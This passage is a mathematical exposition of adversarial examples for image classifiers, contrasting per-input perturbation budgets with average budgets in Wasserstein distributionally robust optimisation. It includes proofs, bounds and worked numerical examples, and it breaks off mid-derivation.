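# Adversarial examples under per-input budgets and distributionally robust optimisation under average budgets

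## Background: adversarial examples, distributions, and the cost of moving one into another

An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Measuring how well a model withstands such changes requires setting a limit on how much the attacker may change. A per-input budget limits how far each input may move. An average budget limits only the mean over all inputs, so the attacker can leave most inputs alone and move a few of them a long way. Per-input budgets come from research on the security of neural networks, and average budgets come from distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), a field between statistics and operations research that studies how to make decisions that hold up under the worst probability distribution in some set. The two subjects are connected because an attacker who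 alters inputs also alters their distribution, and the Wasserstein distance measures how much movement is needed to turn one distribution into another.

### Classifiers, losses and attacks

A classifier is a function from inputs to labels. For images, the input $x$ is a list of pixel values, the label $y$ is one of a fixed number of classes, and $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. A loss $\ell(\theta;x,y)$ measures how badly the model does on one example. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its mean over a data set is the error rate. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5 and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Engineers train networks on cross-entropy because it changes smoothly with the model's output, whereas the zero-one loss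 is constant except where the label flips, so gradient methods can't use it. Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so an attacker can keep raising it after the label has flipped.

A norm measures the size of a change $\delta$ to an input. The Euclidean norm $\|\delta\|_2$ is ordinary length, and the max norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel. The distance between two inputs is then $d(x,x')=\|x-x'\|$. Every norm has a dual norm,

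$$\|g\|_*=\max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} g\cdot\delta ,$$

which matters because of what happens when $g$ is the gradient of the loss at $x$: the best move of length $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\|g\|_*$, provided that $\varepsilon$ is small. Take $g=(3,-4)$. An attacker with a Euclidean limit moves along $g$ and gains about $5\varepsilon$. With a max-norm limit, the attacker raises the first coordinate by $\varepsilon$, lowers the second by $\varepsilon$, and gains about $7\varepsilon$. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the dual of the max norm is the sum of absolute values.

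Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest Euclidean change that would make a classifier give an image a chosen wrong label, and their approximate search found a barely visible one for every image they tried. One of their small networks for handwritten digits had a test error of 1.64%. Deliberate changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, which suggests that the direction of a change matters more than its size.

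Szegedy and colleagues let the distance differ from image to image. Most later work fixes the distance and asks how much harm the attacker can do within it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a fast method for this, the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss (the max-norm move in the example above). They also fed the resulting images back into training, an early form of adversarial training. The formulation now in general use is that of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

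$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;x+\delta,y)\Bigr].$$

The inner maximisation attacks one example, and the outer minimisation trains the model against that attack. In practice the inner step is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss and, if the result is more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, moves it back within that distance. The outer step is an ordinary training update on the perturbed examples. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used this method to train networks that reached more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST) and 46% on small colour photographs (CIFAR10) against the strongest attacks they tried.

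Those figures depend on how good the attacks were. The loss has many local maxima around each image, and PGD finds one of them, so it gives only a lower bound on the true inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is reassuring, though they accepted that isolated higher maxima could exist. A certificate instead gives a computed upper bound on the loss or error that any admissible attack can cause. Computing the exact maximum is generally intractable. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) shows that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, the common piecewise-linear units.

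### Moving one distribution into another

The examples come from a distribution $P$, which is known only through a sample of $n$ examples. The sample's empirical distribution puts mass $1/n$ on each example. An attacker who alters the examples turns this distribution into another, $Q$.

To say how far apart $P$ and $Q$ are, one needs a plan for turning the first into the second. Such a plan is a coupling. It states how much mass travels from each point $x$ to each point $x'$, under two bookkeeping rules: the amounts leaving a point add up to its mass under $P$, and the amounts arriving at a point add up to its mass under $Q$. A plan may split the mass of one point between several destinations. Formally, a coupling $\pi$ is a joint distribution of $x$ and $x'$ with $P$ and $Q$ as its two marginals. The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ comes from the cheapest plan when moving a unit of mass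 over a distance $d$ costs $d^p$:

$$W_p(P,Q)=\Bigl(\inf_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\bigl[d(x,x')^p\bigr]\Bigr)^{1/p}.$$

The $p$-th root turns the transport cost back into a distance. At $p=\infty$, the maximum replaces the mean, so $W_\infty$ is the smallest value, over all transport plans, of the longest distance that any mass travels.

A small case can be worked by hand. Let $P$ put a third of its mass on each of the points 0, 2 and 6 on a line, and let $Q$ put a third on each of 1, 2 and 11. With equal numbers of equally heavy points, splitting never makes a plan cheaper, so only the six one-to-one plans need checking. Three of them are enough to see the pattern:

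| Plan | Distances moved | Mean distance | Root of mean square | Largest move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0→1, 2→2, 6→11 | 1, 0, 5 | 2 | 2.94 | 5 |
| 0→2, 2→1, 6→11 | 2, 1, 5 | 2.67 | 3.16 | 5 |
| 0→1, 2→11, 6→2 | 1, 9, 4 | 4.67 | 5.72 | 9 |

The plan in the top row, which keeps the points in order, is the best of the six for every $p$, so $W_1=2$, $W_2=\sqrt{26/3}\approx 2.94$ and $W_\infty=5$. At $p=\infty$ only the longest move counts, and the plan in the second row does equally well because the longest move in both plans is from 6 to 11.

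The three distances rise with $p$. Pydi and Jog (2019) note in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* that, in general, $W_p\le W_q\le W_\infty$ whenever $p\le q$. An attacker with a radius of 2 can turn $P$ into $Q$ if the limit is on $W_1$, but needs a radius of about 2.94 at order 2 and of 5 at order $\infty$. The same number is a stricter limit at a higher order because raising distances to a higher power gives a single long move more weight relative to many short ones.

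### The worst distribution in a set

Ordinary training minimises the mean loss under one distribution. DRO replaces that distribution with a whole set $\mathcal{P}$, the ambiguity set, and minimises the worst mean loss in it:

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\bigl[\ell(\theta;x,y)\bigr].$$

(We use a supremum rather than a maximum because sometimes no single distribution attains the worst value.) In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) credit the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Early ambiguity sets likewise fixed a few moments and left everything else free. But very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so these sets include implausible ones that plentiful data would rule out. Later researchers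 turned to sets that contain every distribution within some radius of a reference distribution, where the radius can shrink as data accumulate. One such set is the Wasserstein ball, which contains all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the reference.

Protection over such a ball can guard against sampling error or against an actual attacker. For sampling error, if the true distribution lies within the ball around the empirical one, the worst-case loss over the ball is an upper bound on the expected loss on unseen data. Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, give this as a reason to hope that robustness on the training set will carry over to the test set. For an attacker, the ball describes what the attacker can do. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but a radius that is sensible for one purpose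 may not suit the other.

Examples have labels as well as inputs, and the attacker changes only the inputs. Sinha and colleagues enforce this by making the cost of moving $(x,y)$ to $(x',y')$ infinite whenever $y\neq y'$. Without that rule, an attacker could leave a picture of a cat untouched and relabel it "dog", which would raise the loss but show nothing about the model. The rule assumes that the old label still fits the moved input, which is reasonable for small moves but less so for long ones. If the attacker turns a handwritten 3 into a perfect 8, for example, it is still labelled 3. An average budget permits some moves of that length even when its radius is small.

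Pydi and Jog apply the Wasserstein limit to each class separately, so their attacker cannot use budget left over from one class, such as cats, on another, such as dogs. Staib and Jegelka, like Sinha and colleagues, pool the budget over all examples, as do the formulas below. At $p=\infty$ the two approaches are equivalent, because budget left over from one input cannot be used on another.

### The two budgets in one notation

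For a fixed model, write $V_p(\varepsilon)$ for the worst-case loss, the highest expected loss that an attacker can cause in the Wasserstein ball of order $p$ and radius $\varepsilon$. With a per-input budget it is

$$V_\infty(\varepsilon)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Bigl[\max_{d(x',x)\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;x',y)\Bigr],$$

and with an average budget of finite order $p\ge 1$ it is

$$V_p(\varepsilon)=\sup_{Q:\;W_p(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\bigl[\ell(\theta;x,y)\bigr].$$

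The subscript in $V_\infty$ is there because a per-input budget is the case $p=\infty$ of the Wasserstein ball. If the attacker has $n$ examples and moves each $x_i$ to a single new place $x_i'$, the average budget reads

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n d(x_i',x_i)^p\le\varepsilon^p .$$

With 100 images, $p=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the squared distances can total at most 1 under the average budget. The attacker can move all 100 images by 0.1 each, only four by 0.5 each, or only one by 1. A per-input budget of 0.1 allows only the first of these attacks.

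Throughout, $\varepsilon$ is a radius in units of distance and $p$ is the order of the average. The symbol $\rho=\varepsilon^p$ is the same budget in units of cost, and $\gamma$ is the penalty per unit of cost when the attacker faces a penalty for perturbation instead of a budget. The order $p$ does not depend on the choice of norm on the inputs. For example, one can average squared distances ($p=2$) while measuring each distance in the max norm.

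The most misleading difference between papers' conventions is that some budgets limit a distance and others a squared distance. Staib and Jegelka take the $p$-th root, so their $\varepsilon$ is a distance. Sinha and colleagues usually set the transport cost to a squared norm and take no root, so their $\rho$ limits a mean squared distance, and a budget of $\rho=0.01$ corresponds to a radius of 0.1. A reader who took 0.01 for a distance would underestimate the attacker's strength tenfold. The symbol $\rho$ also stands for the radius of a per-input ball in *Does Order Matter* (2026), the adversarial loss itself in Mądry and colleagues, and the data distribution in Pydi and Jog. Staib and Jegelka write $\gamma$ for a coupling and $\lambda$ for the Lagrange multiplier on the budget.

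### Three ideas that sound similar

Some researchers average over random perturbations of one input. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, measure robustness on a scale from the mean loss over such perturbations to the worst loss. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, require a model to withstand most perturbations of each input rather than all. Neither approach lets an attacker perturb one input less in order to perturb another more.

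The Wasserstein distance can also compare two single images, with pixel brightness as the mass that moves. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, use this distance to set a per-input budget for attacks, which is an unusual choice. A radius of 0.1, for example, allows 10% of an image's mass to move by one pixel.

Much of DRO measures closeness with an f-divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same points. In *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, Gao and Kleywegt (2016) point out that every distribution in a Kullback–Leibler ball gives zero probability wherever the reference distribution does. Around a finite data set, the adversary can therefore reweight existing examples but not alter them.

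## A per-input budget as the extreme case of an average budget

If no input moves farther than $\varepsilon$, the mean of (distance moved)$^p$ is at most $\varepsilon^p$. Every attack that respects a per-input budget therefore also respects the average budget of the same radius, so an attacker with the average budget can do at least as much harm. Staib and Jegelka state this for a fixed model as $V_\infty(\varepsilon)\le V_p(\varepsilon)$ for every order $p$. They also state that the per-input attacker is exactly as strong as an attacker who may choose any distribution in the Wasserstein ball of order $\infty$. This second result needs some conditions, which ordinary applications meet.

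### Why the average-budget attacker is at least as strong

For each example $(x,y)$, let $T(x,y)$ be a point within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ where the loss is highest. The best per-input attack replaces every $x$ by $T(x,y)$ and keeps the labels. This changes $P$ into a new distribution $Q_T$, and the expected loss under $Q_T$ is $V_\infty(\varepsilon)$.

It remains to check that $Q_T$ lies in the Wasserstein ball of order $p$. The map $T$ is itself a transport plan from $P$ to $Q_T$, one that sends all the mass at $x$ to $T(x,y)$. A cheaper plan may exist, but the Wasserstein distance uses the cheapest, so it can only be smaller than what $T$ costs:

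$$W_p(P,Q_T)^p\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\bigl[d(x,T(x,y))^p\bigr]\;\le\;\varepsilon^p .$$

So $Q_T$ is one of the distributions available to the average-budget attacker, and $V_p(\varepsilon)\ge V_\infty(\varepsilon)$.

The same comparison holds between two finite orders. If $p\le q$, Jensen's inequality gives $W_p\le W_q$, so the ball of order $q$ lies inside the ball of order $p$ and $V_q(\varepsilon)\le V_p(\varepsilon)$. The worst-case loss therefore never increases as $p$ rises from 1 to $\infty$, and the per-input value is its minimum.

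This ordering holds for a fixed radius $\varepsilon$ but can fail for a fixed cost budget $\rho$. When $\rho$ is below 1, the radius $\rho^{1/p}$ grows with the order $p$, so an attacker with a higher order has a larger radius and may well do more harm than one with a lower order.

### Equality at $p=\infty$

To prove the equality, we need to show that no distribution in the ball of order $\infty$ gives a higher expected loss than the best per-input attack. Let $Q$ be a distribution in this ball, and take a transport plan from $P$ to $Q$ in which no mass moves farther than $\varepsilon$. Mass that starts at $x$ with label $y$ ends up within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, where the loss is at most $\max_{d(x',x)\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;x',y)$. This bound applies to each part of the mass at $x$, even if the plan splits it between several destinations. Averaging over $P$ shows that the expected loss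 under $Q$ is at most $V_\infty(\varepsilon)$.

Both halves of the proof skip over technicalities. One is whether a worst point exists, since a discontinuous loss can approach its supremum over a ball without reaching it. We can easily fix this by choosing $T(x,y)$ so that the loss there is within a small $\eta$ of the supremum, which uses no more of the budget, and then letting $\eta$ shrink to zero.

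Measurability is harder to handle. When $P$ is a continuous distribution, the attacker has to choose destinations for infinitely many inputs, and these choices can be so irregular that the mean loss is undefined. Pydi and Jog point out that Staib and Jegelka implicitly assume that a measurable map attains the maximum at every input. Pydi and Jog instead let the attacker randomise with a Markov kernel, which assigns each input a probability distribution over destinations and is, by definition, regular enough for the mean to exist. They prove the equality for such attackers in any separable Hilbert space, including the usual space of pixel vectors.

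The remaining gap is at the edge of the ball, because $W_\infty$ is an infimum over plans. $W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon$ only guarantees that, for every $k$, some plan has a longest move below $\varepsilon+1/k$. Pydi and Jog show that some of these plans converge to one whose longest move is at most $\varepsilon$. For unusual costs this convergence argument can fail, and *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) gives an example. The inputs lie uniformly along the left edge of a unit square, and the loss is 1 on the right edge and 0 elsewhere. Crossing to the point directly opposite costs 102, while crossing to a higher or lower point costs 101 plus the difference in height. Every input can therefore cross for a little over 101, but none can cross for exactly 101, so a per-input attacker with a limit of 101 causes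 no loss. Yet the uniform distribution on the right edge is at a $W_\infty$ distance of exactly 101 from the original, because there are plans whose longest move is as close to 101 as one likes. An attacker who may pick any distribution in the closed ball of radius 101 therefore causes a loss of 1.

The problem arises because the cost jumps from 0 to at least 100 as soon as a point moves. Zhang and colleagues prove that the equality holds, with the maximum inside the expectation as in the formula for $V_\infty$, whenever the space is complete and separable and the cost is finite and continuous. Any norm on $\mathbb{R}^d$ qualifies. The rule against changing labels can also satisfy the finiteness condition, because at $p=\infty$ any finite cost above $\varepsilon$ forbids a label change as effectively as an infinite one. If both sides use the strict limit $<\varepsilon$ instead of $\le\varepsilon$,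 the only remaining condition is measurability, which is automatic on a finite data set.

At finite $p$, including or excluding the boundary makes no difference for $\rho>0$, because $V_p$ is a concave function of the cost budget $\rho$ and hence continuous there. It is concave because an attacker can apply one attack to part of the mass at every input and a second attack to the rest, which makes both the cost and the loss weighted averages of those of the two attacks. Under a per-input budget, the value can jump. For example, if the only input is at 0 and the classifier gets everything from 1 onwards wrong, then under the zero-one loss $V_\infty(\varepsilon)$ is 0 for $\varepsilon<1$ and 1 at $\varepsilon=1$. In contrast, $V_1(\varepsilon)=\varepsilon$ for $\varepsilon\le 1$, because the attacker can move a share $\varepsilon$ of the mass to 1.

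### Per-input budgets that the attacker sets

On a data set of $n$ examples, the two budgets fit into one formula. Write

$$m_i(t)=\max_{d(x',x_i)\le t}\ell(\theta;x',y_i)$$

for the worst loss within a distance $t$ of input $i$. The per-input attacker causes a mean loss of $\frac1n\sum_i m_i(\varepsilon)$. An average-budget attacker who moves each input to one new place causes

$$\sup_{t_1,\dots,t_n\ge0}\;\Bigl\{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n m_i(t_i)\;:\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i^p\le\varepsilon^p\Bigr\}.$$

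To see why, take any attack within the average budget and let the radius $t_i$ be the distance it moves input $i$. These radii satisfy the constraint, and the attack does no more harm than the best attack within them. Conversely, the best attack within any radii that satisfy the constraint is within the average budget. So an average-budget attack is a per-input attack in which the attacker first chooses the radii. The attacker can always set every radius to $\varepsilon$, which gives a second proof that $V_\infty\le V_p$.

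Suppose that there are two inputs, that $\varepsilon=1$, and that the loss starts at zero and rises by 3 per unit of distance at one input and by 1 at the other. The best radii are then:

| Order $p$ | Radius at the steep input | Radius at the flat input | Mean loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 0.45 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 1.13 | 0.78 | 2.08 |
| $\infty$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |

At order 1, the attacker uses its whole budget on the steep input. At higher orders, long moves use more of the budget, so the radii become more similar and the attacker's advantage over the per-input attacker shrinks from 50% at order 1 to 4% at order 4.

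In a large data set, the average budget approaches the per-input budget slowly as the order $p$ grows, because one of the $n$ inputs can use the whole budget and move $n^{1/p}\varepsilon$. With 60,000 inputs, this distance is 245$\varepsilon$ at order 2 and still 4.8$\varepsilon$ at order 7. The order has to reach about 115 before every input must stay within 1.1$\varepsilon$, though typical inputs stay within that limit at much lower orders. Staib and Jegelka trained networks on MNIST with $\varepsilon=0.1$ at orders 2, 3, 4 and 7, stored a radius for each training image, and found that the radii concentrated around 0.1 as the order grew. This trend agrees with the theory, but the radii are not exact optima because the attack was a one-step approximation, and a histogram of the bulk can't rule out a few long moves.

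### When one input has to be split

The formula with chosen radii can fall slightly short of $V_p(\varepsilon)$, because the Wasserstein ball lets the attacker split the mass of one input between several destinations. The problem is worst for the single input at distance 1 from an error. With $p=1$ and $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$, an attacker who must move the whole input can't reach the error and causes no loss, but one who can split it moves half the mass to the error and causes a loss of $\tfrac12$.

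With more inputs the gap nearly disappears, because the attacker needs to split at most one of them. Gao and Kleywegt prove in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* that whenever a worst-case distribution exists, there is one that puts mass on at most $n+1$ points. It moves $n-1$ inputs whole and divides at most one between two destinations. An exchange argument explains why. Suppose the attacker has split two inputs, each between a near and a far destination. The attacker can shift a little mass from near to far for one input and from far to near for the other, in proportions that keep the total budget used fixed. The loss changes linearly under such a shift, so either the shift or its reverse leaves the loss at least as high. The attacker continues in that direction until one of the two inputs is whole again, and repeats this until at most one input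 is split.

The formula is exact once it allows that one split, and sometimes it is exact without a split. If the loss is concave in the input and the input space is convex, the attacker can move the whole split input to the average of its two destinations, which causes at least as much loss and uses no more of the budget. The losses of neural networks are generally not concave in the input, but concavity isn't necessary. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) proves that the formula is exact without a split for linear regression with squared loss at every order from 2 to $\infty$.

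For other losses, Staib and Jegelka bound the shortfall in a lemma that simplifies a result of Gao and Kleywegt. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and no mass moves farther than $D$, an attacker who moves inputs whole comes within $LD/n$ of $V_p(\varepsilon)$. This is because the attacker can leave the one input whose mass would otherwise be split where it was, which saves budget and gives up at most $LD$ of loss on an example with weight $1/n$ in the mean.

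Staib and Jegelka call the error negligible, and for images it usually is. If pixels range from 0 to 1 and the max norm measures distance, $D$ is at most 1 and the error is at most $L/n$. But $D$ can grow with $n$ when the inputs are unbounded. The split input might use the entire budget, which lets its mass travel $n^{1/p}\varepsilon$ on average, and the bound becomes $L\varepsilon\,n^{1/p-1}$. This bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ at order 2 but does not shrink at order 1. The zero-one loss has no slope $L$, but leaving out one input removes at most one misclassification, so the shortfall is at most $1/n$, or 0.01 percentage points on a test set of 10,000 images.

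Gao and Kleywegt cut every input into $K$ equal parts and move each part whole. This divides the error bound by $K$, so they can make the error as small as they like by increasing $K$. The attack in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) also splits inputs. It first searches for several candidate destinations for each input and then optimises how much of the input's mass goes to each, whereas earlier attacks sent all of the mass to one destination.

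### A bound in the other direction

The inclusion says that the average-budget attacker is at least as strong, but not by how much. A limit follows from Markov's inequality. Let $s$ be the share of the mass that an attack moves farther than $t$. Each unit of that mass costs more than $t^p$, and the total cost is at most $\varepsilon^p$, so $s\,t^p\le\varepsilon^p$ and

$$s\le\Bigl(\frac{\varepsilon}{t}\Bigr)^p .$$

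The table gives the largest share that can move beyond a few multiples of $\varepsilon$.

| Order $p$ | Farther than $2\varepsilon$ | Farther than $4\varepsilon$ | Farther than $10\varepsilon$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/10 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/100 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/256 | 1/10,000 |

Now suppose that the loss always lies between 0 and $M$. Mass that moves at most $t$ suffers no more than the worst loss within $t$ of its starting point. For mass that moves farther, the loss is at most $M$, which is no more than that worst loss plus $M$. Adding the two parts gives

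$$V_p(\varepsilon)\;\le\;V_\infty(t)+M\Bigl(\frac{\varepsilon}{t}\Bigr)^p\qquad\text{for every }t>0.$$

For the error rate, $M=1$. If a classifier errs on at most 10% of inputs when each can move by up to $4\varepsilon$, then at order 2 an attacker with an average budget of $\varepsilon$ can't raise its error above $10\%+6.25\%=16.25\%$.

The bound is usually loose because it counts the budget twice. Reaching $V_\infty(t)$ may require moving many inputs by nearly $t$, which leaves the attacker less budget for the long moves in the second term. Still, the constant can't be improved in general. If every input is just over $4\varepsilon$ from the nearest error, then $V_\infty(4\varepsilon)=0$ and the attacker at order 2 can cause errors on almost 1/16 of the mass.

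Pydi and Jog use the same inequality to limit how well any classifier can do against a per-input attacker. They pair up examples from two equally common classes by a transport plan. If two paired examples are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, the attacker can move both to their midpoint, where every classifier gets one of them wrong. Markov's inequality limits the share of pairs that are farther apart than that, so the error of every classifier is at least $\tfrac12\bigl[1-(W_p/2\varepsilon)^p\bigr]$, where $W_p$ is the distance between the classes. They found that bounds of this type are often too loose for practical use.

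The upper bound on $V_p$ requires a bounded loss. Suppose the only input is at 0, the loss is $x^2$, and $p=1$. An attacker who moves a share $s$ of the mass to $\varepsilon/s$ uses exactly the budget $\varepsilon$ and raises the mean loss to $s(\varepsilon/s)^2=\varepsilon^2/s$. This grows without limit as $s$ shrinks, even though $V_\infty(t)=t^2$ is finite for every $t$. Stefansson and colleagues leave out orders below 2 for this reason. Gao and Kleywegt show that $V_p(\varepsilon)$ is infinite for every positive radius whenever the loss grows faster than the $p$-th power of distance.

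### Why no per-input radius is large enough

Few inputs can move far under an average budget, but when the input space is unbounded, no finite per-input budget, such as $100\varepsilon$, covers everything the average budget allows. The attacker can move any share $s$ of the mass by $\varepsilon s^{-1/p}$, at a mean transport cost of $s\cdot\varepsilon^p/s=\varepsilon^p$. With $p=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the attacker can move 1% of the mass by 1, 0.01% by 10, or one part in a million by 100. Every average-budget ball around a finite data set therefore contains distributions outside the order-$\infty$ ball of any finite radius.

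If the attacker cannot split inputs and must move each of the $n$ inputs whole, no input can move farther than $n^{1/p}\varepsilon$. A per-input budget of that radius therefore contains all such attacks, though the radius grows with the data set. A finite radius also exists when inputs are bounded, but only trivially. If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, a max-norm radius of 1 allows every image to become any other, and an average-budget ball of any positive radius already contains moves of that length.

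These rare long moves can be the attacker's best option. Gao and Kleywegt consider a single input at 0 on the half-line, with $p=1$ and a loss that is zero up to a threshold $a>0$ and then rises as $x-a$. If the attacker moves a share $s$ of the mass to $\varepsilon/s>a$, the mean loss is $\varepsilon-sa$. This loss grows as $s$ shrinks, so the supremum $V_1(\varepsilon)=\varepsilon$ is a limit that no distribution in the ball reaches. A per-input attacker with $\varepsilon<a$ causes no loss.

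The difference also matters when the ball is meant to guard against sampling error. If the true distribution has unbounded support, some of its mass lies farther than any fixed $\varepsilon$ from every point of a finite sample, so a ball of order $\infty$ around the sample excludes the true distribution at every radius. Pydi and Jog credit this observation to Bertsimas and colleagues and give it as the reason work on DRO has rarely used $p=\infty$.

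## How an average budget is spent to cause errors

Under the zero-one loss, every input that the attacker turns into an error adds the same amount to the error rate, and pushing it farther adds nothing. Inputs differ only in how much an error costs. Write $r_i$ for the distance from $x_i$ to the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong when the label is $y_i$, so that $r_i=0$ if it already gets $x_i$ wrong. Mass that travels from $x_i$ to an error costs at least $r_i^p$ per unit, and the attacker pays exactly that by going to the nearest one. Mass that moves without reaching an error wastes budget, so the attacker leaves it in place. The attacker therefore only has to choose the share $s_i$ of each input to move:

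$$V_p(\varepsilon)=\max_{0\le s_i\le 1}\Bigl\{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\;:\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\,r_i^p\le\varepsilon^p\Bigr\}.$$

This is a fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited capacity with goods that can be cut up. Here all the goods have the same value, so it is best to take the lightest first and cut the last one to fit. Any other attack moves some mass at one input while leaving mass correctly classified at another input that needs less budget. Swapping equal amounts of the two keeps the error rate the same and frees some budget. Le and colleagues credit the knapsack formulation to Ho-Nguyen and Wright's *Adversarial classification via distributional robustness with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2023).

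Raising distances to a power does not change their ranking, so attackers with different values of $p$ all go through the inputs in the same order, starting with those nearest to an error. The value of $p$ only affects how far they get. The per-input attacker follows the same order and stops at distance $\varepsilon$.

### A worked example with ten inputs

Suppose ten correctly classified inputs lie at distances 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on up to 5 from their nearest errors, and the budget is $\varepsilon=2$. A per-input attacker can cause errors on the four inputs within distance 2, so the error rate is 40%.

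At order 2, the squared distances may total $10\times 2^2=40$. The seven nearest inputs cost

$$0.25+1+2.25+4+6.25+9+12.25=35,$$

which leaves 5. The eighth input is at distance 4 and costs 16, so the attacker can move 5/16 of it. The error rate is $7.3125/10$, or 73.1%. At order 1, the distances may total 20. Eight inputs cost 18, and the remaining 2 pays for 4/9 of the ninth, at distance 4.5, which gives 84.4%. The table adds two higher orders.

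| Order $p$ | Total budget | Inputs flipped whole | Cost of these | Share of the next input | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 8 | 18 | 0.44 | 84.4% |
| 2 | 40 | 7 | 35 | 0.31 | 73.1% |
| 4 | 160 | 6 | 142.2 | 0.12 | 61.2% |
| 10 | 10,240 | 4 | 1,082.7 | 0.96 | 49.6% |
| $\infty$ | none shared | 4 | – | 0 | 40% |

The average-budget attacker does better because it can use budget that the per-input attacker must leave unused. Measured in squared distance, the four per-input flips use only 7.5 of the 40 available at order 2. Most of the remaining 32.5 belongs to the six inputs that a move of 2 cannot flip, and the rest is left over from the four that it can. The average-budget attacker pools all of this and uses it on inputs 5 to 8.

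### The equivalent per-input radius

Let $R$ be the distance of the last input that the average-budget attacker touches. A per-input attacker with radius $R$ flips the same inputs, plus whatever remains of the last one. In the example, $R=4$ at order 2, and a per-input attacker with that radius flips eight inputs instead of 7.31. In a data set of thousands of images the difference is negligible, so $V_p(\varepsilon)\approx V_\infty(R)$, where $R$ solves

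$$\frac1n\sum_{i:\,r_i\le R} r_i^p\approx\varepsilon^p .$$

If the budget is large enough to flip everything, any radius that reaches the farthest input will do.

The radius $R$ is at least $\varepsilon$ unless the budget flips every input. It depends on the distances $r_i$, and hence on both the data and the classifier, so it is not a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$. Suppose a second classifier has all ten inputs at distance 3. With $\varepsilon=2$, the per-input attacker flips none. At order 2, each flip uses 9 units of budget, so the average-budget attacker flips 4.44 of the ten inputs and $R=3$. This classifier is better than the first against both attackers, but the gap between the attackers is larger, at 44 percentage points instead of 33.

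By the knapsack argument, a classifier keeps its error rate below some level $\alpha$ only if the attacker runs out of budget before flipping the nearest share $\alpha$ of inputs, so $\alpha$ times the mean of $r^p$ over that share must be at least $\varepsilon^p$. In the first example with $p=1$, the nearest three distances add up to 3, so the error rate stays within 30% only if the total budget is at most 3, which means $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.3. Against a per-input attacker, the error rate stays within 30% for any radius below 2.

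In finance, the mean over the worst share of outcomes is called the conditional value-at-risk. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that limiting errors over a Wasserstein ball amounts to optimising the conditional value-at-risk of the distance to misclassification. If $\alpha$ is so small that the worst share is a single input, only the input nearest to an error matters. The best linear classifier is then the maximum-margin one, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest example. For larger $\alpha$, they show that training a robust linear classifier is equivalent to minimising a regularised ramp loss, which is 1 for an error and falls linearly to 0 as a correctly classified input gets farther from the boundary.

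How large is the average-budget attacker's advantage when the budget is small? Suppose that the inputs near the boundary are spread evenly over distance, with a share $\kappa$ of all inputs per unit. A per-input budget then adds $g=\kappa\varepsilon$ to the error rate. Flipping everything up to distance $R$ costs an average-budget attacker

$$\int_0^R \kappa\,t^p\,dt=\frac{\kappa R^{p+1}}{p+1}.$$

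Setting this equal to $\varepsilon^p$ gives the equivalent radius and the errors that the attacker adds:

$$R=\varepsilon\Bigl(\frac{p+1}{g}\Bigr)^{1/(p+1)},\qquad \kappa R=(p+1)^{1/(p+1)}\,g^{\,p/(p+1)} .$$

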